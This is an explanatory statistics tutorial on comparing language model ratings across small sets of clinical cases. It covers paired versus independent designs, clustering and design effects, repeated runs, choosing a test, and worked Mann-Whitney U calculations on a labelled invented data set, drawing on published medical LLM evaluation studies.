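# Comparing language model scores on about thirty clinical cases: significance tests, confidence intervals and reporting

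## Two models scored on thirty clinical cases

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Since 2023 medical researchers have published hundreds of studies of how well these models handle clinical questions. In many of them, the researchers collect a few dozen cases, such as patient records, invented vignettes or questions that patients ask, and put every case to two or more models. Clinicians then rate each answer, often from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and the researchers compare the ratings to decide whether one model is better. This comparison needs statistics because thirty cases are a tiny part of the cases a model would be used on, and another thirty might have favoured the other model.

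Buhr, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models*, compared ChatGPT-4o, which runs on its maker's servers, with Llama 3, which they ran on a laptop. They wrote 25 cases of head and neck cancer and gave them to both models and to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on treatment. Four board members rated the medical adequacy of every recommendation on a six-point scale. ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.7 and Llama 3 averaged 4.3. A Mann-Whitney U test, a standard way to compare two groups of ratings, gave a p-value below 0.001, and the researchers called Llama 3 significantly inferior.

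The size of that study is ordinary. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 articles from the first nine months of 2023 and found that 64.3% of the evaluations by medical professionals used 50 or fewer questions, most often with two raters. A later review of 71 studies, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), found that rating scales most often had five points and that panels generally had five members or fewer.

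### The cases as a sample

A hospital wants to know how a model would do on the next patient, so the thirty cases serve as a *sample* from a wider *population* of cases. How researchers choose the cases determines which population that is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities*, compared a model with a clinician on 30 questions of the kind that families ask in intensive care. Two clinicians wrote the questions from topics that come up in family meetings, bedside updates and phone calls. They dropped any that were too technical, too specific to one disease or dependent on one patient's data, and they did not try to cover end-of-life care. The results therefore apply to common, general questions but not to the hardest conversations.

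Özbakkaloğlu, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling*, gathered 40 questions about coronary bypass surgery from web searches, patient forums, hospital websites and their own clinics. They acknowledge that this may have introduced selection bias. The questions were not drawn at random, but the usual formulas for significance tests and confidence intervals assume random sampling and cannot correct for a sample that differs from its population. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, a small study at one hospital, includes a warning that its agreement rates may not carry over to centres with a different mix of cases.

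The *estimand* is the quantity in the population that a study tries to estimate. For two models, A and B, it might be the mean difference in rating (B's rating minus A's, averaged over all cases of the relevant kind) or the difference in the share of answers that clinicians find acceptable. Which model is better depends on the outcome and the cases, so two estimands can favour different models. In the study by Buhr and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o had the higher mean rating, but Llama 3 agreed with the tumour board more often on whether to aim for cure or palliative care, in 23 of 25 cases compared with 21 for ChatGPT-4o.

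### From thirty cases to the population

A significance test starts with a *null hypothesis*, usually that the estimand is zero, meaning that neither model gets higher ratings than the other over the whole population. If this were true and researchers repeated the study many times, each time with thirty fresh cases, chance alone would produce some gap between the models in most of the repeats. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap in either direction at least as large as the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 means that equal models would show a gap at least that large in 3 studies out of 100. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

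The p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equal, so it cannot be the probability that they are. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the models are equal either, because the study may have been too small to reveal a difference. A very small p-value does not necessarily mean a large difference. In the tumour board study, the p-value was below 0.001 for a difference of 0.4 points on a six-point scale, and whether 0.4 points would matter to a patient is a clinical question.

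A *confidence interval* shows the size of a difference directly by putting a range around the estimate. For an estimated gap of 0.4 points, an interval from 0.3 to 0.5 would pin the difference down well, while one from −0.2 to 1.0 would leave open whether there is any difference. The "95%" describes the procedure, which should produce intervals containing the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It does not mean that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, although *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that readers commonly take it that way. The paper also explains that when a two-sided test at the 5% level and a 95% interval rest on the same approximation, the test rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the interval excludes zero. The interval is therefore worth reporting because it gives both the test result and the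 size of the difference.

*Coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be lower than 95%. The true value is unknown in a real study, so statisticians check coverage by simulation. They fix a true value, generate thousands of artificial data sets from it, compute an interval from each one and count how many of the intervals contain that value.

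*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. It grows with the number of cases and the size of the difference, and shrinks as the scores become more scattered. Some researchers use it to choose their sample size. *A comparative analysis of large language models*, which compares three models on questions about oral cancer, set the significance level at 5% and the power at 80%. It had no comparable earlier study to go by, so it assumed a "medium" difference, which gave a minimum of 30 evaluations. If the true difference is that size, one such study in five would still miss it, and more would if the difference is smaller. The minimum also refers to evaluations rather than cases, as the study put twenty questions to each model.

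### Ratings, yes/no outcomes and measurements

The right method depends on the type of score, and one study can produce several types. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues (2026) used the cases of 65 patients with a rare tumour. Five clinicians rated, from 1 to 5, how closely the recommendations of two models, OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the decisions of the hospital's specialists.

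Those ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. Özbakkaloğlu and colleagues told their raters to score an answer's scientific accuracy as 1 if it contains major errors that could mislead or harm, 2 if it has several important errors, 4 if it is largely accurate with minor deficiencies, and 5 if it is free of errors. Going from 1 to 2 adds one point, as does going from 4 to 5, but no clinician would call them the same improvement. A mean rating treats them as the same, while medians and rank-based methods use only the order. Researchers still average ratings because a mean is easy to read, and this is defensible as long as they remember that it assumes equal steps.

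A *yes/no outcome* has two values, such as correct or incorrect. Researchers often make one by splitting a rating scale at a cutoff. Harbrücker and colleagues counted a rating above 3 as agreement, which gave OpenAI o1 50 successes out of 65 and DeepSeek-R1 35, a gap of 23 percentage points. When they counted only a rating of 5, with the same answers and raters, the successes fell to 35 and 27, a gap of 12 points. Canpolat, Aksu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, counted 5 and above on a seven-point scale as adequate, then repeated the count from 6 upwards to see how much the result depended on the cutoff. That check is sensible, and it is better still to fix the main cutoff before anyone has seen the ratings.

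*Continuous* scores are measurements on a scale with equal steps, so averages and differences have a plain meaning. The usual example is answer length, which is strictly a count but has so many possible values that analysts treat it as continuous. In the bypass study, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 213 words and ChatGPT's about 189. Readability formulas, which combine sentence length with word length, also give continuous scores.

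### Why so few cases, and why thirty is not a magic number

Expert time is the main limit on the number of cases. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a 2024 review, found that most studies had clinicians or other people rate 100 outputs or fewer. It lists the constraints as the number of qualities to score, the complexity of the task, the number of raters and the funding. In *Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on only 13 headache cases, using two styles of prompting. Three specialists each scored all 182 responses on six qualities, which came to 1,092 scores per specialist. The researchers scheduled a break after each case to limit fatigue.

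Sometimes few suitable cases are available. Chen and colleagues searched fifteen years of case records in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 13 suitable cases. Harbrücker and colleagues started from 753 cases that their hospital's sarcoma board had discussed in about a year, and 65 met their criteria.

According to the *central limit theorem*, the average of a large number of independent scores varies from sample to sample roughly along a bell curve, the normal distribution, whatever the individual scores look like. Many simple tests and intervals rely on this approximation. It improves gradually as the number of scores grows, with no threshold at thirty, the number that a common rule of thumb treats as "large". The improvement is slow when scores bunch at one end of the scale, as ratings of good models tend to do. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations of yes/no scores that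 the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with a hundred questions.

A sample of thirty may consist of ratings rather than separate cases. Canpolat and colleagues had thirty ratings for each model, but these came from three clinicians rating the same ten vignettes, so the study contained ten cases.

### An invented data set

This data set is invented and small enough to check by hand. Two models, A and B, answer the same thirty clinical cases, which makes the design *paired* (in an *independent* design, each model gets its own cases). The clinicians agreed on one rating from 1 to 5 for each answer, and no answer was rated 1. Each cell of the grid shows the number of cases with that pair of ratings.

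| | B rated 2 | B rated 3 | B rated 4 | B rated 5 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A rated 2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **A rated 3** | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| **A rated 4** | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| **A rated 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total for B** | 3 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 30 |

The 4 in the row "A rated 3", for instance, means that A scored 3 and B scored 4 on four cases. The models tied on the 17 cases along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. B did better on the 11 cases to the right of the diagonal and worse on the 2 cases to the left.

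A's ratings total 104 and B's total 115. The means are 3.47 and 3.83, so B leads by 11/30, or about 0.37 points. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as acceptable, A has 15 acceptable answers and B has 20.

Many papers would print only the totals in the margins, or a bar chart of them. Readers could work out both means and both counts of acceptable answers from these totals, but not the 11, the 2 and the 17. Quite different grids have the same margins, including some in which each model wins many cases and B wins only slightly more than A.

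B looks better than A on every measure so far, but its lead is only a third of a point and the two models tied on more than half of the cases. It is still unclear whether B is better on the wider population of similar cases, and if so by how much, or whether another thirty cases could have put A ahead.

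## Choosing a test: which scores are paired and which are independent

The right test for B's lead depends mostly on where the scores came from. An analyst can choose it by checking four things in order: whether both models answered the same cases, what the researchers sampled, whether several scores belong to one case, and whether the outcome is ordinal, yes/no or continuous. The first three need the most care, because a mistake in one of them can make the stated uncertainty wrong by a factor of two or three.

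### Did both models answer the same cases?

Some cases are hard for every model. In a paired design, models A and B answer the same cases, and the analyst subtracts A's rating from B's on each one, which removes the difficulty common to both. In an independent design, the models answer different cases, so A may look worse only because its cases were harder.

Pairing helps by reducing the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated studies. In the invented data set, A's ratings have a variance (roughly the average squared distance from their mean) of 0.74, and B's have 0.90. If the models had answered separate sets of thirty cases, the standard error of B's lead would be √((0.74 + 0.90)/30), or 0.23 points. With pairing, the standard error depends on the case-by-case differences, which have a variance of 0.52, so it is √(0.52/30), or 0.13 points.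 B's lead of 0.37 points is therefore 1.6 standard errors if the sixty ratings are treated as independent and 2.8 if they are paired. Separate sets would need about 95 cases per model to match the paired precision.

Pairing helps more when the models tend to do well and badly on the same cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the gain in precision from the covariance of the two models' scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together, and recommends the paired analysis wherever it is practicable. In the invented data the correlation is high, at 0.69. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a smaller gain for six models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference in accuracy from about 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and five of the fifteen comparisons were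 significant with or without it.

Medical studies often run tests for independent groups on paired scores. Buhr and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which is meant for two independent groups, although both of their models had answered the same cases. In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) put 33 questions from ten clinical scenarios to five chatbots. Two nurses rated every answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, clarity and conciseness. The researchers averaged the nurses' totals and compared the chatbots with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the Mann-Whitney test to more than two independent groups. This analysis treated the scores as if each chatbot had answered different questions.

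The overall p-value was 0.02. Among the ten pairs of chatbots, only DeepSeek (median 11.5 out of 12) and ChatGPT (median 10) differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.04 after correction for multiple tests. The researchers say that the small number of questions and the correction may have kept them from detecting smaller differences. They do not discuss pairing, although a test for scores on the same questions, such as the Friedman test, might well have detected some of those differences.

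The opposite mistake, running a paired test on two unrelated sets of cases, is worse because the analyst has to pair the cases arbitrarily, and the p-value then depends on the order of the rows in the file.

Missing answers can also break pairs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 100 coding problems. One model's requests for one problem returned nothing because of a technical failure, so they dropped that problem for every model to keep the comparison paired. A reply without usable code would have scored zero. Clinical studies can follow the same rule by counting a model's refusal to answer as a result and rating it, and by asking again or dropping the case for both models if the connection fails.

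### What did the researchers sample?

*Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* distinguishes three units that are easy to confuse: the one scientists want to draw conclusions about, the one each measurement describes, and the one the statistical analysis counts. They are the same only if every sampled unit yields a single score. In *Unit of Analysis Guide, Part 2*, for example, Churchill, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe a data set with 100 observations of complications after breast reconstruction, from only 50 women. A woman's two breasts share her age, her health and often her surgeon, so the second observation adds less information than one from a new patient would.

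*Pseudoreplication* means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if each were a new unit. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes the term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert and applies it to evaluations that pool several answers to the same question.

What counts as the sample also depends on the claim the researchers want to make. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The nursing study could be estimating either. Zhou, Jia and colleagues used every case-based question in a training manual and gave this as their reason for not calculating a sample size. If those 33 questions are the whole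 target, the only uncertainty comes from the nurses and from variation in the chatbots' answers, and one answer per question is not enough to measure that variation. If the target is oncology nursing in general, the 33 questions are a sample, and the choice of questions adds uncertainty too.

### Thirty cases and three clinicians

Suppose three clinicians each rate both models on thirty cases, giving ninety ratings per model. A test that treats all ninety as independent can make the standard error too small. For example, if all three clinicians had entered the same ratings in the invented data set, every difference would appear three times. The standard error of B's lead would fall from 0.13 to 0.075, although the second and third clinicians had added no information about other patients.

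Real clinicians disagree, so extra ratings help somewhat by averaging out individual judgement. How much they help depends on the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the total variance in scores that lies between clusters rather than within them. A cluster here is one case with its three ratings. An ICC of 1 means that ratings of the same case are identical. An ICC of 0 means that they are no more alike than ratings of different cases. The *design effect*, which Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling, turns the ICC into a penalty, with m as the number of scores per cluster:

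design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the number of independent scores that would carry the same information. In the nursing study, the ICC between the two raters' total scores was 0.554. If three clinicians each rated thirty cases with that level of agreement, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.554, or about 2.1, and their ninety ratings would carry as much information as about 43 cases with one rating each.

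In *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025), four physicians each interviewed three models (Grok 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) that played patients. The physicians rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as whether the symptoms were coherent and the conversation flowed naturally. This produced 84 ratings from only 12 conversations.

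For each pair of models, the researchers ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test for ratings, on 28 pairs, one for each physician and criterion. This treated one physician's seven ratings of a conversation as independent. No difference was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.07. In the same passage, the researchers acknowledge that each comparison has only four paired observations, one per physician. An exact signed-rank test on four pairs cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so with four pairs no difference could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

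Even four is too high a count for a claim about patients in general, because each model played only one patient. Grok, GPT-4 and Claude had different cases (pneumonia, a urinary infection and a skin infection), so a gap between their scores could come from the case rather than the model. Elhilali and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the small panel and the fact that about 80% of ratings were 4 or 5, and they call the comparison exploratory. They also report an ICC of 0.165, which means the physicians agreed very little with each other. This ICC doesn't measure how similar one physician's seven ratings of a conversation were, so it can't be used to calculate the penalty for pooling the criteria.

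### Running a model again

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some researchers put each case to the model several times. Miller splits the variance of an average score over n cases, with K runs of each, into two parts:

variance of the average = between-case variance / n + between-run variance / (n × K)

More runs shrink only the second part of the variance, while more cases shrink both. In Miller's example, scores are yes/no and the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

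Repeated runs may help much less with real models. In the coding experiment, Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran every model five times on the 99 problems they kept. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Pooling all 495 runs as if they were separate problems gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone. These figures come from one benchmark at a setting that keeps answers fairly consistent, and repeated runs would help more where answers vary more.

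In the invented data, adding cases would lower the standard error of B's lead more than repeating runs would. If a quarter of the variance in the case-by-case differences comes from run-to-run variation, which is about the share in the median coding model's scores, five runs of every case would lower the standard error from 0.13 to 0.12 and require 150 answers per model. Sixty cases with one run each would lower it to 0.09 with 60 answers per model. Clinicians have to spend time writing new cases. Extra runs cost almost nothing, but each extra answer still has to be rated.

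Some studies use another language model as judge instead of the clinicians, and repeated calls to the same judge can also miss the main source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three language models as judges on a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and repeated calls to the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%.

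### Questions that share a scenario

The nursing study's 33 questions came from ten scenarios, an average of 3.3 per scenario. The researchers do not report how similar the scores within a scenario were. If we assume an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2.3 × 0.3, or 1.69, and the 33 questions give about as much information as 20 independent ones. That equivalent number ranges from 10, for an ICC of 1, to 33, for an ICC of 0.

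Published values cover most of that range. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated an ICC of 0.74 for school maths problems that differed only in details such as names and numbers, and a median of 0.034 for programming tasks from the same software project. With the first value, 33 questions would give as much information as 12 independent ones, and with the second, as much as 31.

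For some clinical questions, the correlation within a case seems to be nearer the low end. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) tested four models on 189 licensing exam cases with two to four questions each. If answers within a case were independent, DeepSeek-R1 would have answered every question correctly in 76.6% of the cases. It did so in 79.9%, and the other three models also came within about three points of their expected figures. The correlation within a case was therefore weak, at least for multiple-choice questions submitted in separate conversations. The nursing researchers opened a new session for each scenario rather than for each question, so a chatbot's earlier answers may have influenced its later ones.

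For a comparison of two models on the same questions, the relevant ICC is that of the *differences* in score. Difficulty that a scenario poses for both models cancels out, so a scenario affects the differences only if it suits one model better than the other. Clustering therefore usually reduces the precision of a paired comparison less than that of one model's average. In the nursing study, ignoring the pairing tends to make p-values too large, and ignoring the grouping of questions by scenario tends to make them too small. We can't tell which effect was stronger without the individual scores.

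### Remedies, and where they fail

The simplest remedy is to average until every sampled unit has one score per model. If three clinicians rate each answer, averaging their ratings leaves thirty differences between the models. If 33 questions come from ten scenarios, averaging the differences within each scenario leaves ten. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, describes this approach as particularly suitable for very few clusters because it needs no special correction.

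Averaging leaves only ten differences, which makes the test weak, and gives a scenario with two questions as much weight as one with five. It can also hide disagreement, since an average of 3 could come from one clinician who gave 1 and another who gave 5. This is why *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the spread of ratings for each item.

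*Clustered standard errors* keep every score and adjust the uncertainty estimate instead. Social scientists developed them, and Miller introduced them to model evaluation. The ordinary formula uses each score's deviation from the average. The clustered formula also adds the products of the deviations for every two scores in the same cluster. To compare two models on the same questions, the analyst applies the formula to the differences between their scores. For example, if B's average lead is 0.37 and B wins two questions from the same scenario by one point each, both deviations are 0.63, and their product of about 0.4 raises the variance. If B wins one by a point and loses the other by a point, the deviations are 0.63 and −1.37, and their product of about −0.9 lowers the variance. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the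 ordinary one, while on another reading test it was only 1.1 times the ordinary one.

The formula estimates the variation between clusters from the data, and ten clusters are too few to do this well, so the result is usually too small. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters a nominal 5% test can produce 8% to 12% false positives. Analysts can also resample whole clusters with the bootstrap, as Kaplan (2026) does in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* with questions that each have six paraphrases, but this is also unreliable with few clusters. Qiu found that such 95% intervals had a coverage of 93% with 20 groups of maths problems and 85% with 10. For programming tasks, coverage was 53% with two projects and 0% with one. Ignoring the clusters reduced coverage for the ten maths groups to 51%. Small-sample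 corrections help, but none can estimate the variation between clusters from a single cluster.

A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates the average difference between the models and gives each case or scenario its own random offset. It can handle unequal clusters and more than two models. Mandujano Reyes extends Miller's approach with a mixed model and shows that this can easily go wrong. With offsets for exam subjects but not for questions, the standard error was 1.57 percentage points, close to the unpaired value. Adding question offsets reduced it to 1.30. In a simulation with weak clustering, the software estimated the variation between clusters as exactly zero and in effect fitted an ordinary regression.

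The recommended statistical model gives each scenario the same offset for every language model, so the offset cancels in any comparison between language models. If some scenarios favour one language model, the analyst has to add a separate offset for each combination of language model and scenario, or the standard error of the difference will ignore the clustering.

Mixed models also produce too many false positives when there are few clusters. In simulated trials with six clusters, *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found false-positive rates of about 8.5% for uncorrected mixed models and 18.5% for generalized estimating equations, a method that relies on clustered standard errors. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* advises corrections such as Kenward-Roger or Satterthwaite for mixed models with fewer than 30 to 40 clusters.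 Each cluster in such trials receives only one treatment, whereas both models in a comparison can be tested on every scenario, so the false-positive rates may differ. For a study with ten scenarios, averaging is the safer main analysis, and a corrected mixed model can serve as a check.

### From design and outcome to test

For paired scores, the choice of test depends on the type of outcome. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is for numeric scores and ranks the case-by-case differences. McNemar's test is for pass/fail outcomes and uses only the discordant pairs, the cases where one model succeeds and the other fails. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods in simulations of small evaluations and recommends the Wilcoxon test and the mid-p version of McNemar's test for 15 to 100 paired items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer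 than 15 items.

The invented ratings are paired and ordinal, so the right test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For the counts of acceptable answers, the right test is McNemar's. In the table, "average first" means averaging the scores for each case and model, which for yes/no scores gives the share of successes.

| Design | Ordinal ratings | Yes/no outcome | Continuous measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
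| Two models, same cases, one score per case | Wilcoxon signed-rank | McNemar | Paired t-test or Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Two models, different cases, one score per case | Mann-Whitney U | Fisher's exact test | Welch's t-test or Mann-Whitney U |
| Two models, same cases, several raters or runs | Average first, then Wilcoxon signed-rank | Average first, then Wilcoxon signed-rank | Average first, then paired t-test |
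| Two models, different cases, several raters or runs | Average first, then Mann-Whitney U | Average first, then Mann-Whitney U | Average first, then Welch's t-test |
| Two models, same questions, fewer than about 40 scenarios | Average the differences per scenario, then Wilcoxon signed-rank | Average the differences per scenario, then Wilcoxon signed-rank | Average the differences per scenario, then paired t-test |
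| Two models, same questions, more scenarios | Mixed model for ordinal data | Clustered standard error of the difference, or logistic mixed model | Clustered standard error of the difference, or mixed model |
| Three or more models, same cases | Friedman | Cochran's Q | Repeated-measures analysis of variance |
| Three or more models, different cases | Kruskal-Wallis | Chi-squared test | Welch's analysis of variance |

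## The Mann-Whitney U test for two separate sets of cases

The Mann-Whitney U test compares two groups of scores using only their order. Frank Wilcoxon described a version of it in 1945, and Henry Mann and Donald Whitney developed it two years later, which is why some papers and programs call it the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The test needs independent groups, but the invented ratings are paired, so for this section suppose that model A answered questions about thirty patients and model B about thirty others, with the same ratings as before.

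### Ranking the sixty ratings

The analyst first pools all sixty ratings and sorts them from lowest to highest, ignoring which model earned them. The lowest rating gets rank 1 and the highest gets rank 60. Equal ratings each get the average of the ranks they occupy, called the *mid-rank*. For example, seven answers are rated 2, so they occupy ranks 1 to 7 and each gets rank 4.

| Rating | Answers from A | Answers from B | Both | Ranks occupied | Mid-rank |
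|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 8 to 25 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 26 to 49 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 50 to 60 | 55 |

The next step is to add up the ranks for each model. B's ranks sum to 3 × 4 + 7 × 16.5 + 12 × 37.5 + 8 × 55 = 1,017.5, and A's sum to 812.5. As a quick check on the arithmetic, the two sums must total 1,830, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 60.

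U for model B is B's rank sum minus the smallest rank sum B could have had. If all of B's ratings had been below all of A's, B would have held ranks 1 to 30, which add up to 465. So U is 1,017.5 − 465, or 552.5.

U can also be calculated without ranks, by comparing each of B's thirty ratings with each of A's thirty. B's rating is higher in 424 of these 900 comparisons, lower in 219 and equal in 257. Adding half the ties to the 424 gives 552.5, the same U as before. Dividing U by 900 gives 0.61, an estimate of the Mann-Whitney effect.

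Each model has its own U, and the two add up to 900, so A's is 347.5. Papers and programs differ in which one they report. Both give the same two-sided p-value, but readers need to know which model the reported U belongs to in order to tell which did better.

### From U to a p-value

If the model made no difference to the ratings, B would be expected to win half of the comparisons, so the mean of U under the null hypothesis is 450. B's total is 102.5 above that. Whether this is a lot depends on how much U varies from study to study by chance, and its variance under the null hypothesis has a formula:

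variance of U = (n₁ × n₂ / 12) × [(N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t) / (N × (N − 1))]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings for the two models, N is their total and t is the number of ratings in each tied group. The last term corrects for ties. The tied groups contain 7, 18, 24 and 11 ratings, so the sum of t³ − t is 336 + 5,814 + 13,800 + 1,320, or 21,270. Dividing by 60 × 59 gives 6.01. The variance is 75 × (61 − 6.01), or about 4,124, and the standard deviation is its square root, 64.2.

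U is 102.5 / 64.2 = 1.60 standard deviations from its mean, a distance called z. With groups of this size, U approximately follows a normal distribution, and a normal variable falls at least 1.60 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. If these ratings had come from sixty different patients, the study would not have shown a significant difference between the models.

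A permutation test gives a p-value without the normal approximation. If the choice of model makes no difference, every way of dividing the sixty ratings into two sets of thirty was equally likely. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which U is at least as far from 450 as the observed value. There are about 118 quadrillion divisions, but an efficient algorithm can find the share without listing them all. For the invented ratings, the exact p-value is 0.113, compared with 0.110 from the normal approximation.

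Suppose model A gets ratings of 2, 3 and 3, and model B gets 4, 4 and 5. There are 20 ways to divide six ratings into two groups of three, one for each model. B has the higher rating in all nine comparisons in one of these divisions and the lower rating in all nine in another, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the smallest p-value that three ratings per model can give, so a study of that size can never reach 0.05 with this test.

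### What software does with ties

Exact p-values used to be practical only for data without ties. When all the scores differ, the null distribution of U depends only on the sizes of the two groups, so the same printed table or short program works for every study. With ties, the distribution also depends on how many scores share each value, so the computer has to recalculate it for each data set.

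Programs therefore follow different rules. According to its documentation, SciPy's *mannwhitneyu*, a function in a widely used Python library, computes an exact p-value by default if one of the groups has eight or fewer scores and there are no ties. Otherwise it uses the normal approximation with a correction for ties. An analyst can request the exact method for any data, but that method does not correct for ties, and the function does not warn about them. On the invented ratings, the exact method would give a p-value of about 0.13. For small groups with ties, SciPy recommends the function's permutation option.

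In R, a free statistics language, the same ratings can give slightly different p-values in different versions. When scores were tied, older versions used the normal approximation and gave a warning that they could not compute an exact p-value, as in the birthweight example in PSIAIMS's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum (Mann Whitney-U) in R*. Version 4.6.0 added exact tests for tied data, according to the release notes in *github r-hub/R v4.6.0*. R now computes an exact p-value when each group has fewer than 50 scores, with or without ties, according to the current manual page, R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*.

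Another small discrepancy comes from the *continuity correction*. U changes in steps while the normal curve is smooth, so many programs move U half a point closer to its mean before computing z. With thirty ratings per model, the correction only changes the p-value from 0.110 to 0.112, but it can matter much more with few scores. In SciPy's example, which compares the ages of five men and four women at diagnosis, the approximate p-value is 0.11 with the correction and 0.09 without it, and the exact value is 0.11.

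Many ties are normal with 5-point ratings. Even if both models' ratings were spread evenly over the scale, a fifth of the comparisons would be ties. In the invented data, 29% are. The share is much higher for good models, whose ratings bunch at the top. Mid-ranks lie closer together than the ranks 1 to 60 would, so ties reduce the variance of U, and an analysis that ignores them overstates the p-value. In the invented data, ignoring ties only raises the standard deviation of U from 64.2 to 67.6 and the p-value from 0.11 to 0.13. With more bunching, correcting for ties can change the conclusion.

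### A study with separate cases

Most comparisons of language models give both models the same cases, so the Mann-Whitney U test is not often the right choice. It is suitable when each model writes its own cases. In *Generating occlusion clinical cases with large language models* (Abozaed, Alshenaiber and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.8-Max each wrote 54 teaching cases for dental students about occlusion, the way the upper and lower teeth meet. Claude's tenth case has no particular connection with Qwen's tenth, so the cases can't be paired.

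Two specialists, who did not know which model had written which case, scored all 162 cases on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. Each case's final score was the average of the two specialists' totals, which could range from 6 to 30. Claude averaged 27.94, Gemini 27.41 and Qwen 27.13. For Claude against Qwen, U was 1,949.5 out of a possible 2,916 (54 × 54), and the p-value was 0.002, or 0.006 after correction for comparing three pairs of models. The other two pairs did not differ significantly.

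The ratings of clinical accuracy show how much the correction for ties can change the p-value. Claude's cases got a 5 in 107 of 108 individual ratings, and Qwen's in 90 of 108. After averaging, 53 of Claude's 54 cases and 39 of Qwen's had the top score. The study's counts give a U of 1,837.5. With the correction for ties, the standard deviation of U is about 100 and the p-value is 0.0002, as the researchers report. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 163 and the p-value 0.02.

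The 54 cases from one model are less clearly independent of each other. Each model wrote all its cases in one continuous reply in a single session, so the cases may resemble each other, as Abozaed and colleagues acknowledge. They found that scores did not differ significantly between the first and second half of each session, did not rise or fall with the order of the cases, and were almost uncorrelated between neighbouring cases. As they say, these checks do not prove independence. If a whole session goes slightly better or worse than usual, the scores of all its cases shift by the same amount, and comparisons within the session cannot reveal the shift.

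With one session per model, the researchers also cannot separate such a shift from a real difference between the models. Even a small shift could matter. If only 2% of the variance in scores lay between sessions, the design effect for 54 cases would be 1 + 53 × 0.02, or about 2.1, and the p-value for Claude against Qwen would rise from 0.002 to roughly 0.03, or 0.10 after the correction for three pairs. Ten sessions of five or six cases each would have taken little extra work and allowed the researchers to estimate the variation between sessions.

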